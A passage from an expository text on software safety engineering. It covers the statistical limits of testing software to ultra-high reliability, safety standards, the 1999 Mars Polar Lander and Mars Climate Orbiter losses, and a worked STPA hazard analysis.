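A straight line through the logarithms of these numbers implies that each correction divides the failure probability by about four. If the line continued, the probability would fall below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ once developers had removed 23 faults. But they can only remove a fault after it has caused a failure, and the 23rd would do so about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

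The straight line overstates A1's improvement, since the last three corrections to A1 each reduced the failure probability by less than half. Nobody can check whether the line holds beyond the range of the data. Even if it does, the model saves little testing, because the last fault found causes failures nearly as rare as those the developers are trying to rule out.

Slower systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input per minute and that testers can run a thousand times faster than in service. With a failure target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the last fault in the six programs would still take 19 to 66 years to appear.

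### What a clean record can prove

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what an observer may conclude from a program that has never failed. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test, and adjusts it to the results. If all rates seemed equally plausible at first and the program has then run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is:

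t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a year without failure, the program has only an even chance of surviving a second year. The chance that it fails in the next ten hours is about 1 in 880. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would require 10 billion hours without failure, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

An assessor who had good reasons to expect the program to be reliable could start from a more favourable prior and would need less testing. But for extreme targets, almost all of the confidence would then come from the prior. Peter Bishop and others introduced conservative Bayesian inference in 2011 partly because assessors find it hard to justify a complete prior distribution. The assessor states only a few probabilities that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the prior that gives the worst result among those that fit them.

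The cautious approach requires much more testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) compares the two approaches for the claim that a program has a 99 per cent chance of handling its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act) correctly. An assessor who initially considers all failure probabilities equally plausible needs 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who specifies only how likely the failure probability is to be below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴ needs 46,861, even though those three likelihoods match the first assessor's. If the program fails once during testing, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

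*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who slightly doubts that test outcomes are independent, for example by allowing a 5 per cent chance that successes tend to follow successes. As the program passes more tests, the assessor's worst-case confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 first rises, then levels off and finally sinks towards zero. Even a program that met the target would be expected to fail eventually, so after an enormous number of passes the more likely explanation is that the tests were all alike, or that whatever checked the answers was missing failures. The effect depends on the assessor ruling out the possibility that the program has no faults. Preliminary results suggest that it is much weaker if the assessor allows for that possibility.

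### Standards that grade the work

Most safety standards avoid the measurement problem by treating random hardware failures and design faults differently. The control-system standard IEC 61508 gives every safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a limit on dangerous failures. For a function that works continuously, the limit runs from 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4, and for one that acts only on demand, from 1 in 10 demands to 1 in 10,000. Engineers must show by calculation that random hardware failures stay within the limit. They control design faults with development methods that the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the level.

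Software takes on the safety integrity level (SIL) of the function it serves, including that level's reliability requirement. Yet the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't require a demonstration that the software meets this requirement. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call this an apparent oddity in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. They knew of very few cases in which a developer had demonstrated compliance to an assessor's satisfaction, and thought such demonstrations should be routine.

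Aviation uses DO-178C, which sets how rigorous software development must be according to the worst effect a software failure could have. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D. At Level A, their tests have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C states that a level does not indicate the software's failure rate.

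A program approved under such a standard has been through reviews and tests that remove many faults, and has records that let an outsider check this. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) cites the large amount of safety-critical software in service as evidence that the approach works. This use in service is fair evidence that the practices are worth having, but it can't separate their effect from that of cautious design and mechanical backups.

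Engineers can't tell from these practices how many faults remain or how often the inputs will trigger them. Knight and Leveson's programs went through the same acceptance procedure, yet their failure rates differed widely. Programs from professional teams working to Level A would presumably differ less, but engineers still can't infer a program's failure rate from the methods used to develop it. The methods also offer limited protection against wrong requirements.

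Without a failure probability for the software, analysts can also misjudge the risk from the rest of the machine. Ashmore describes a fault tree in which an accident happens if a program, A, and a mechanical part, B, both fail, or if a third part, C, fails alone. B fails with a probability of 1 in 100 and C with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Analysts who have no figure for the software sometimes enter an absurdly low one, such as 10⁻³¹. C then accounts for practically all the calculated risk, and engineers will work on improving it. If the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the program, A and B fail together once in 10,000 times, so they are ten times as likely as C to cause the accident.

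### Targets that testers can reach

Ashmore, who works at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers should quantify software reliability where they can, even if only to within a factor of ten. By the rule above, 4.61 million passed tests support a failure probability below one in a million with 99 per cent confidence. His test system ran 320 cases per second on each processor core, so one core could run that many in about four hours.

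Some programs are small enough for testers to try every possible input. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals can form about 134 million combinations, which a 32-core machine would test in less than four hours at Ashmore's speed. If a program has too many inputs for this, testers may still be able to try every input that should trigger an emergency action. They would then know that the program never fails to respond to one of those inputs, though they would have to consider false alarms separately.

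Butler and Finelli were writing about programs that control something continuously and must almost never fail, so this does not contradict them. A reactor protection system acts only on demand, and testers can simulate each demand as a separate trial. According to Salako and Zhao, the software-based protection system at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had a target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, and a hardwired second system had a target of 1 in 10,000. About 4,600 simulated demands without a failure would support the software target with 99 per cent confidence. Demonstrating SIL 4 with 95 per cent confidence takes failure-free testing over 30,000 demands for an on-demand function, and over 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, for a continuous one. Ashmore accepts that millions of hours of testing stretch plausibility.

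The bath's program falls between these cases. Its error would more than double the risk of scalding if it occurred in more than 1 bath in 10 million. A tester would need to run 30 million simulated baths without a failure, which takes just under a year at one per second. Faulty thermometers would also have to be as common in the simulated baths as in real ones.

Designers can reach somewhat lower figures by combining two kinds of claim. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, pair a complex program, which will fail occasionally, with one so simple that it may have no faults. If the first fails once in 1,000 demands and the second has a 1 in 100 chance of containing any fault, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Designers can multiply the two probabilities because whether the second program contains a fault doesn't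 depend on the input. But the 1 in 100 is an expert's judgement about a proof or an analysis, and is as hard to check as any other prior.

### "Proven in use"

Developers often hope to use operating history instead of testing. In a case that Ladkin and Littlewood describe as common, a client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. The rule requires only 46 million hours at 99 per cent confidence.

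Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the rule applies only under conditions that the client has not met. The software must start each run from a known state, or behave as if it did. The logs must include every failure, even any that another failure concealed. The inputs must occur with the same frequencies in the new use as in the old one. For an operating system, a run lasts from start-up to shut-down, and the exact sequence of inputs in one run will probably never recur. A protection system that resets after every demand comes much closer to meeting the conditions.

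They insist that the frequencies be identical, not just similar. For example, in some critical software a special combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, which stops the normal function. The maker leaves this mode out of its logs as irrelevant. If the new installation occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail each time, even though all its other inputs match the record. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

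No real installation repeats its predecessor exactly, so the condition, taken literally, would rule out almost every claim based on experience. How much a difference matters depends on the target failure probability. If the new use differs from the old in 1 demand in 10,000, the difference can raise the failure probability by at most 1 in 10,000. An increase of that size is tolerable when the target is 1 in 1,000 but far too large when it is 1 in 1,000,000.

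Neither the Therac-20's record nor Ariane 4's met these conditions. Nobody counted the Therac-20's blown fuses as software failures, and Ariane 4's inputs did not include Ariane 5's velocities.

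## The Mars losses of 1999 and accidents caused by interactions between components

A failure probability for software measures how often a program departs from its specification. A program that never does so has a failure probability of zero, but it can still contribute to an accident. In a component interaction accident, each part meets its own requirements, but the way the parts interact causes a loss. Leveson calls these "system accidents" in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*. In *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) attributes them to interactive complexity and tight coupling, which means that parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee and too quickly for anyone to intervene. She thinks computers have made both worse.

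### Accidents without a failed part

The nursing-home bath could have such an accident. Suppose the mixing valve's specification lets it run hot for the first five seconds to clear cold water from the pipe, and the interlock's specification requires it to ignore the thermometer for those five seconds while the reading settles. Both rules are sensible and both parts pass their tests, but a resident who puts a hand under the tap straight away gets scalded.

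A list of part failures would miss this accident because no part has failed. More reliable parts would not prevent it, and neither would a second interlock with the same specification. Someone has to compare the two specifications to notice the overlap.

NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999, ten weeks apart, and both losses have served as examples of accidents caused by interactions between components. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the missions, and Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft.

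### Mars Polar Lander

Mars Polar Lander arrived on 3 December 1999. It turned its antenna away from Earth to enter the atmosphere, as planned, and nobody heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traces the loss to the software logic for detecting touchdown.

Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled when the leg touched the ground. The descent engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown only if two readings in a row showed contact.

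Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, while it was still hanging from its parachute. The people who had tested the legs knew that this movement could make a sensor give a false touchdown signal for a few hundredths of a second. The software was not supposed to use the sensor data until the radar measured an altitude of 40 meters, about a minute later, when any false signal would have ended.

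Simplified, the program worked like this:

```
every 10 milliseconds, for each leg:
    if this reading and the last one both show touchdown:
        landed = true
    if landed and the sensor is good and the gate is open:
        stop the engines

once, at 40 meters, for each leg:
    if this reading and the last one both show touchdown:
        mark the sensor as failed
    open the gate
```

A false signal at 1,500 meters sets "landed" to true, and nothing here ever sets it back to false. At 40 meters the sensor correctly shows no contact, so the program treats the sensor as good and opens the gate. On the next pass all three conditions hold, and the engines stop. The lander, which was descending at about 13 meters per second, would have fallen for a little over two seconds and hit the ground at about 22 meters per second (50 miles per hour) instead of the planned 2.4. Engineers corrected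 the program for the next lander, due to fly in 2001, by adding one line that sets "landed" to false on every pass.

A sensor permanently stuck in the "touchdown" position would have been less dangerous than a working one, because the software would have ignored it. JPL reports that engineers had tested this case, and the program marked the sensor as failed and stopped the engines once the other legs reached the ground. The test gave the engineers some confidence in the software, but they never tested a signal that came and went.

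Whether a false signal counted depended on its length. A signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two readings in a row, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always did. In between, the outcome depended on when the readings happened to fall. If a signal lasts d milliseconds and starts at a random moment, the probability is:

P(two readings) = d/10 − 1, for d between 10 and 20

After the loss, engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second. By the formula, the six signals had an average probability of one half of being counted as a touchdown. If the three legs behaved independently, at least one would give a false touchdown in about 88 per cent of landings (1 − 0.5³). The true figure may be higher, since each test included one signal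 that was certain to count. JPL's review board called a false touchdown "almost a certainty". The spare sensors made the lander less likely to miss a real touchdown but more likely to register a false one.

### The requirement that did not reach the programmers

The lander's system requirements called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere. This was meant to keep the processor's load constant, because sudden changes in load had caused problems on other missions. The next sentence prohibited using the data until the lander was 12 meters above the surface, a figure that engineers later raised to 40. When they transferred these requirements to the software specification, they left out only that sentence. The testers worked from the specification, so nobody tested the missing requirement.

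The full sentence might not have been enough either. It was meant to protect against false signals but did not mention them, and a programmer could have thought the program met it because, above 40 meters, the program did nothing with the stored result. JPL suggests that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might also have thought this requirement already dealt with them.

A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, programmers and reviewers went through the touchdown code line by line but did not consider those signals. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about them, did not attend.

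The best chance to find the fault came on 4 June 1998, when engineers unfolded the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown code running. The software registered nothing, even when technicians pushed up on the footpads to simulate a landing, because a mistake in a drawing had caused the sensors to be wired wrongly. The technicians rewired them and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the signals arrived. But nobody unfolded the legs again, though doing so might have revealed the fault. It eventually emerged in a test of the 2001 lander, when an engineer pressed the "touchdown" button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

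### A fault tree that listed the event

Before launch, the project carried out a system-level FMECA but drew fault trees only for certain mechanisms. After NASA lost the first spacecraft in September, more than 50 senior JPL experts drew a fault tree for the lander's descent and landing. The tree included a premature touchdown signal, but Lockheed Martin's description of the software's design and testing left the experts with no concerns. Their final report is dated 1 December 1999, two days before the landing.

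The experts were therefore considering the right event. But to see that it was likely, they also had to know that unfolding the legs produced false signals and that the program would store one for a minute. They could not learn this from a description of what the software was supposed to do. In STPA, the method Leveson proposed in response to such accidents, analysts start from the command to stop the engines and identify when it would be dangerous.

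The lander sent no data during its descent, so this account remains a reconstruction. The project had left out a transmitter for the descent because it would not have helped the lander to land. The board found this defensible for a single project but not for a program that planned more landers. It considered 33 possible failure modes and rated seven plausible, including damage to the heat shield from a micrometeoroid and a landing site too rough to survive. The board had little doubt that the engine shutdown was the most probable cause, but it could not rule out the others. The tests are good evidence that the fault would have destroyed a working lander at 40 meters, but they can't show whether the lander was still working when it reached that height.

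### Mars Climate Orbiter

The spacecraft lost in September was Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that was also supposed to relay the lander's data. It controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressed on its single solar panel and slowly turned the spacecraft, so the wheels had to spin faster and faster to compensate. From time to time, small thrusters fired to let the wheels slow down. Each firing also changed the orbiter's velocity slightly, which the navigators at JPL had to allow for when they calculated its path.

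A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so a firing of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1. The navigation software read this as 1 newton-second and allowed for only 22 per cent of the effect. After n firings that each changed the velocity by Δv, the part it missed was:

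n · Δv · (1 − 1/4.45) ≈ 0.78 · n · Δv

Each error was small, but there were many because the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The navigators apparently assumed that the orbiter closely resembled the earlier Mars Global Surveyor, which sunlight turned much less because its solar panels were symmetrical. Engineers had also planned to flip the orbiter daily to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but they later decided this was unnecessary and did not tell the navigators.

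The orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometers lower than planned. If the error grew in proportion to the number of thruster firings, the expected number would have put the orbiter only 12 to 17 kilometers too low, and it would have survived. This estimate is crude, because an early firing has longer to push a spacecraft off course than a late one, but it suggests that the wrong unit destroyed the orbiter only because the thrusters also fired more often than expected.

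### Warning signs in the navigation data

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the files because of formatting errors. Lockheed Martin emailed the navigators when a firing took place, and they estimated its effect themselves. They began using the files in April 1999, after the formatting was corrected, and noticed within a week that something was wrong with the figures for the firings.

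The error was hard to measure because navigators use the Doppler shift of a spacecraft's radio signal to measure its speed towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that direction. The orbiter's computer calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. Comparing these figures with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake, but the navigators didn't learn of them until long after launch.

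As the orbiter approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways, and the one based only on Doppler data consistently put it closer to the planet. The estimates of its lowest altitude developed like this:

| Estimate | Lowest altitude (km) |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 |
| During the following week | 150–170 |
| About an hour before arrival | As low as 110 |
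| Minimum considered survivable | 80 |
| Recalculated after the loss | 57 |

Engineers discussed another course correction shortly before arrival, but they had not prepared for one and did not carry it out. On 23 September the orbiter fired its main engine, passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and never reappeared. The navigators did not discuss the discrepancies with the spacecraft's engineers until 27 September, and the mistake was discovered two days later.

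### Staffing and management

NASA's board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units, and eight contributing causes. Two of these were the undetected error in the velocity changes and the course correction that nobody made. The other six concern people and organization:

- The navigators did not know the spacecraft well. They joined shortly before launch and took no part in the design reviews or the testing of the ground software.
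- Systems engineering did not manage the transition from development to operations.
- Teams communicated badly. The navigators reported the discrepancies informally and relied on email instead of the formal procedure for anomalies.
- There were too few navigators. The operations project was running three missions, and only the team leader and one other navigator worked on the orbiter.
- Staff lacked training, including in why the interface specification mattered.
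- Nobody appears to have tested the ground software from end to end.

The news report *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter* quotes Tom Gavin, a senior JPL manager, as saying that a single error like this should not have caused the loss. NASA (2000) devoted the investigation board's second report entirely to project management.

Conditions on the lander project were similar. JPL's board found that much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, that a few worked 80, and that many key technical areas depended on one person. The project was supposed to land on Mars for about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*, an outside panel estimated that the failed missions were underfunded by about 30 per cent. Such pressure helps to explain why nobody caught the mistakes, but it doesn't explain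 why the accidents took the form they did, because it would have made any mistake harder to catch, including a badly soldered joint.

### Component fault or interaction?

NASA (2024) lists both losses among 55 significant software incidents since 1962, together with the Therac-25 and Ariane 5. But only the lander fits the definition of a component interaction accident well. Its legs unfolded correctly, its sensors behaved as they had in tests, and its software met its own specification. JPL's board still called the missing reset a software error. The software was correct only by its own specification, because it defeated the purpose of a system requirement that never reached the programmers.

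The orbiter is a weaker example of an accident caused by interactions between components. Its ground program was supposed to report impulse in newton-seconds and did not, so a strict reader can call the loss a component fault. An FMEA of the ground software could have included a row for "impulse too low". Interactions such as the frequent thruster firings and the poor view from Earth did not create the fault, but they made it hard to find and fatal to the mission.

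How an accident is classified affects which remedy looks right. Checking the orbiter's file against its interface specification would have exposed the wrong unit, and NASA's board recommended that kind of audit for the lander. The orbiter's loss therefore supports applying existing methods properly. Checking the lander's touchdown software against its specification would have found nothing wrong, because the specification was incomplete. Finding that fault required comparing the specification with the system requirements and the leg tests, or running the whole landing sequence with working sensors.

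Ladkin (1999) argues that whether a failure counts as a component failure or an interaction failure depends on how one divides the system into subsystems. If the lander's sensors and touchdown software are treated as a single subsystem for detecting the ground, then that subsystem failed, and the loss of the lander was a component failure too. This complicates claims about how common interaction accidents are, such as Leveson's remark, quoted in the trade magazine Control, that "increasingly, accidents are occurring even though nothing failed". Nobody can check such a trend without first agreeing on what counts as a component and which of its requirements apply. However common these accidents are, the loss of the lander shows that they happen and that checking parts one by one can miss them.

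Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, combined a faulty part with software that worked as specified. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to Indonesia's accident investigators, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A false reading also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported later that year that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would quickly recognize and counteract an unwanted activation. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the false sensor reading, which also set off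 several other warnings on the real flights. The assessment depended on the pilots as the bath's FMEA depended on the interlock.

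## System-theoretic hazard analysis step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding faults like the lander's before they cause an accident. An analyst lists the commands that control a machine, works out when each would be dangerous, and asks why it might be given anyway. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method from an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which builds on ideas from the sociologist Charles Perrow and the engineer Jens Rasmussen.

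### Normal accidents and the drift toward danger

Perrow published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A relief valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because a light in the control room had gone out. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving power. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling.

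Perrow argued that such accidents are "normal" in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Leveson attributes component interaction accidents to the same two properties. Adding safety devices helps only partly, because each device can interact with the rest of the system. Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe normal accident theory as one of the two prominent sociological schools that deal with safety in organizations.

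Rasmussen argued in 1997 that people under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting how they work. Each adjustment looks sensible to the person who makes it, but together the adjustments move the organization toward the boundary of safe behavior. An ordinary variation in somebody's work can then set off an accident.

Leveson (2004), in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems*, gives the 1984 Bhopal disaster as an example. Union Carbide's chemical plant in India had gone without refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut its workforce before a worker left out a disk during pipe washing. She thinks something else would have triggered the disaster if the worker had fitted the disk. A similar but less harmful leak had occurred the year before. In beta-factor terms, cost pressure is a common cause that weakens every safeguard at once.

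Rasmussen described risk management as control at several levels, from legislators and regulators down to managers and operators. Leveson kept these levels and extended the idea to the machine and the engineers who design it. She is also more hopeful than Perrow, because she thinks engineers can identify dangerous interactions and design them out.

### Safety as a control problem

In one of her examples, a computer at a chemical reactor in England controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it held the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated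 and discharged its contents into the air.

The computer did what its specification required. The instruction to leave the controls alone, like the Ariane rule of shutting down a unit after an exception, suits some situations and is disastrous in others. The plant lacked a rule that catalyst must not enter the reactor without enough cooling water. In STAMP, such a rule is a safety constraint, and accidents happen when the system does not enforce its constraints. Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem.

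She also calls safety an emergent property, meaning it arises from how the parts of a system interact. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but needs to know what the valve is connected to before judging whether it is safe.

Leveson prefers constraints to chains of events partly because investigators must choose which events to include in a chain. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilot was cleared to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the navigation computer, which selected a beacon called Romeo near Bogotá and turned the aircraft toward mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for this step that all fit the events but suggest different remedies. They include a missing check by the other pilot, a mismatch between the chart and the computer, and the lack of an international standard for navigation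 databases.

STAMP still covers broken parts, since a stuck valve can leave a constraint unenforced. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) interprets control broadly enough to include redundancy, interlocks, company culture, insurance and the law. No accident could count against STAMP under a definition this broad, because after any loss an investigator can point to something that should have prevented it. The model is better judged by whether analysts who use it find more problems. Leveson originally hypothesized only that system theory is a useful way to analyze accidents.

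Nancy Leveson developed the approach at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). The *STPA Handbook* (2018) is for engineers who want to apply STPA to their own projects.

### The control loop

The basic unit of a STAMP model is the control loop, in which a controller sends commands, called control actions, to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. In the nursing-home bath, the program is the controller and the valve positions it sends are its control actions. The water is the controlled process, and the thermometer's readings are the feedback.

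The controller also has a process model, which is the information it holds about the state of the process. For the bath program, this is the stored temperature. Writers on STPA often call the contents of the process model the controller's "beliefs", although in a program these may be a single number in memory. The controller uses a set of rules, called the control algorithm, to choose commands based on the process model.

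The bath's programming error left its process model with a stored temperature of 20 °C when the water was at 60 °C. Opening the outlet would have been right for water at 20 °C. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island had a wrong mental model, believing the relief valve was closed when it was open.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) takes four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it and a way to find out its state. An accident means at least one of these was missing or inadequate.

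Leveson and Thomas describe a harmless case from the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software did not reproduce this, so the pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. The better solution was to add the missing feedback, though an engineer who examined only the pedals would probably have made them stronger.

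### Losses and hazards

STPA has four steps, and the command that stopped Mars Polar Lander's descent engines can illustrate all of them. The analyst first decides which losses to prevent. A loss can be anything stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as a death, a failed mission or a leak of private data.

The analyst then lists the hazards. A hazard must be something the designers can control. Designers of a nuclear power station can control the release of radioactive material, but not the wind. A hazard must also be a state they never want, which rules out "aircraft in flight". Leveson and Thomas advise against naming parts in a hazard, because "brake failure" would distract the analyst from other reasons a vehicle might not stop. They suggest listing at most seven to ten hazards.

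For the lander, one loss and two hazards are enough:

- **L-1:** The lander cannot carry out its scientific mission.
- **H-1:** The lander nears the surface too fast to survive contact (leads to L-1).
- **H-2:** The lander tips over on the surface (leads to L-1).

The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. The lander must approach the surface slowly enough to survive contact, and it must stay upright. The analyst states both constraints without reference to engines, sensors or software, so they apply to any design.

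### The control structure

The second step is to draw the control loops in a diagram called a control structure. Controllers with more authority go at the top, and arrows show commands going down and feedback going up. Leveson and Thomas warn that a downward arrow shows only that a controller can send a command, which may still arrive late or have no effect.

Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody on Earth could intervene in the last stage of the descent. The loop for the shutdown command was entirely on board:

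- **Controller:** the flight software
- **Control action:** stop the descent engines
- **Controlled process:** the lander's descent
- **Feedback:** signals from the three leg sensors, and altitude from the radar
- **Process model:** whether the lander has landed, and whether it has descended to 40 meters

To check the feedback, the analyst works out what information the controller needs to carry out its responsibilities. The software has to stop the engines at touchdown, so it needs information about whether the lander is on the ground. The leg sensors provide this only indirectly, by detecting leg movement, which normally happens at touchdown but can also happen at other times. An analyst could notice this while drawing the diagram, before considering any particular accident.

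The control structure can also include the people who built the lander. Systems engineers control the programmers' work through specifications and get feedback from reviews and tests. In this loop, the dangerous action was issuing a software specification that omitted the sentence prohibiting early use of the sensor data. Investigators can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the counterpart of STPA, to study losses that have already happened.

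### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways this can happen. The controller may not give a command that is needed, may give one that is dangerous, may give it at the wrong time, or may apply it for too long or too short a time. Thomas's slides on the lander name only the case in which the software stops the engines in the air, but the handbook's template also produces the others:

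| Kind | Unsafe control action (UCA) | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The software does not stop the engines when the lander has touched down | H-2 |
| Given | UCA-2: The software stops the engines while the lander is too high to survive the fall | H-1 |
| Wrong time | UCA-3: The software stops the engines more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown | H-2 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: The software stops holding the fuel valves closed while the lander is resting on the surface | H-2 |

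UCA-4 applies only if the valves need a continuous signal to stay closed. If they stay closed after a single command, the command has no duration, so the analyst leaves this row empty.

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the command dangerous, since a command that was always dangerous would be left out of the design. The entry must describe these circumstances by the actual state of the system. "The software stops the engines when it wrongly registers a landing" would be a mistake because it includes one possible cause and could lead the analyst to overlook others.

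"Too high" in UCA-2 also needs a number, which has to come from physics. If the engines stop at height h while the lander is descending at speed v₀, it hits the surface at:

v = √(v₀² + 2gh)

The planned landing speed was 2.4 meters per second, and gravity on Mars is about 3.7 meters per second squared. Suppose, for illustration, that the legs can withstand an impact at 4 meters per second. Then h = (4² − 2.4²) / (2 × 3.7), or about 1.4 meters. In the handbook's examples, such limits appear as "TBD" (to be determined) until engineers work them out.

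Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe control action are provably complete. This is plausible as a way of sorting commands, but an analyst can still miss dangerous circumstances. In the handbook's example of an automatic brake controller for an aircraft, the "given" category alone has three entries: the controller could brake during takeoff, brake too weakly after landing, or brake unevenly so that the aircraft turns.

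At this stage, the analyst lists a dangerous command even if a safeguard might prevent the accident. The bath's FMEA and Boeing's assessment of MCAS, by contrast, both relied on a safeguard. In STPA, "MCAS pushes the nose down when the wings are meeting the air at a safe angle" would be an unsafe control action no matter how quickly the pilots might react.

### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons, and all of them could lead to UCA-2, in which the software stops the engines too high:

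- **Physical failure of the controller:** radiation changes the bit in which the computer stores "landed".
- **Inadequate control algorithm:** the program accepts two readings in a row as proof of a landing, although a brief disturbance can produce them.
- **Unsafe input from another controller:** a test command that someone forgot to remove stops the engines.
- **Inadequate process model:** the software has "landed" on record while the lander is in the air.

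The analyst now has to explain how the process model could become wrong. The software records a landing when a leg sensor signals one, so the sensor must have sent a signal in the air. It could be broken, or there could be a fault in its wiring. The handbook also mentions sensors that report something correct but misleading. For example, a wheel sensor may correctly show zero speed because the wheels have locked, although the aircraft is still sliding. A leg sensor can likewise respond correctly to a leg that is moving because it is unfolding. The complete scenario is:

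> The lander is hanging from its parachute at an altitude of 1,500 meters when its legs unfold. The movement makes a sensor signal touchdown. The software records that the lander has landed and keeps that record. At 40 meters, it starts using the record and stops the engines (UCA-2). The lander reaches the surface too fast to survive (H-1).

The analyst writes out the whole scenario because a list of separate causes, such as "false sensor signal", would not show how the causes combine. Leveson and Thomas say that considering causes one at a time essentially reduces the analysis to an FMEA.

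The analyst also writes scenarios for what can go wrong after the controller has sent a command. The software might command the engines to stop on time, but if a fuel valve sticks open, the lander would tip over. The engines might also stop without a command because the fuel has run out. STPA keeps scenarios like these from the older methods.

Thomas drew the lander's control loop two decades after the accident, already knowing what had happened. An analyst in 1998 could have reached "touchdown signal in the air" by following the procedure, but would then have needed to hear about the leg tests from someone who knew their results. The JPL experts who drew a fault tree before the landing also got as far as a premature touchdown signal. STPA might have taken them further, because a scenario about bad feedback is incomplete until the analyst explains why the feedback is bad. The handbook's own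 example marks such a gap with "Why?" A visible gap makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will ask the engineer responsible for the sensors.

This step probably depends most on the analyst's knowledge and imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find what is missing. Thomas estimates that proper STPA training takes about 40 hours of hands-on instruction.

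### From scenario to constraint

The analyst turns UCA-2 around to get a constraint on the controller: the software must not stop the engines while the lander is more than 1.4 meters above the surface. The scenario makes it possible to be more specific:

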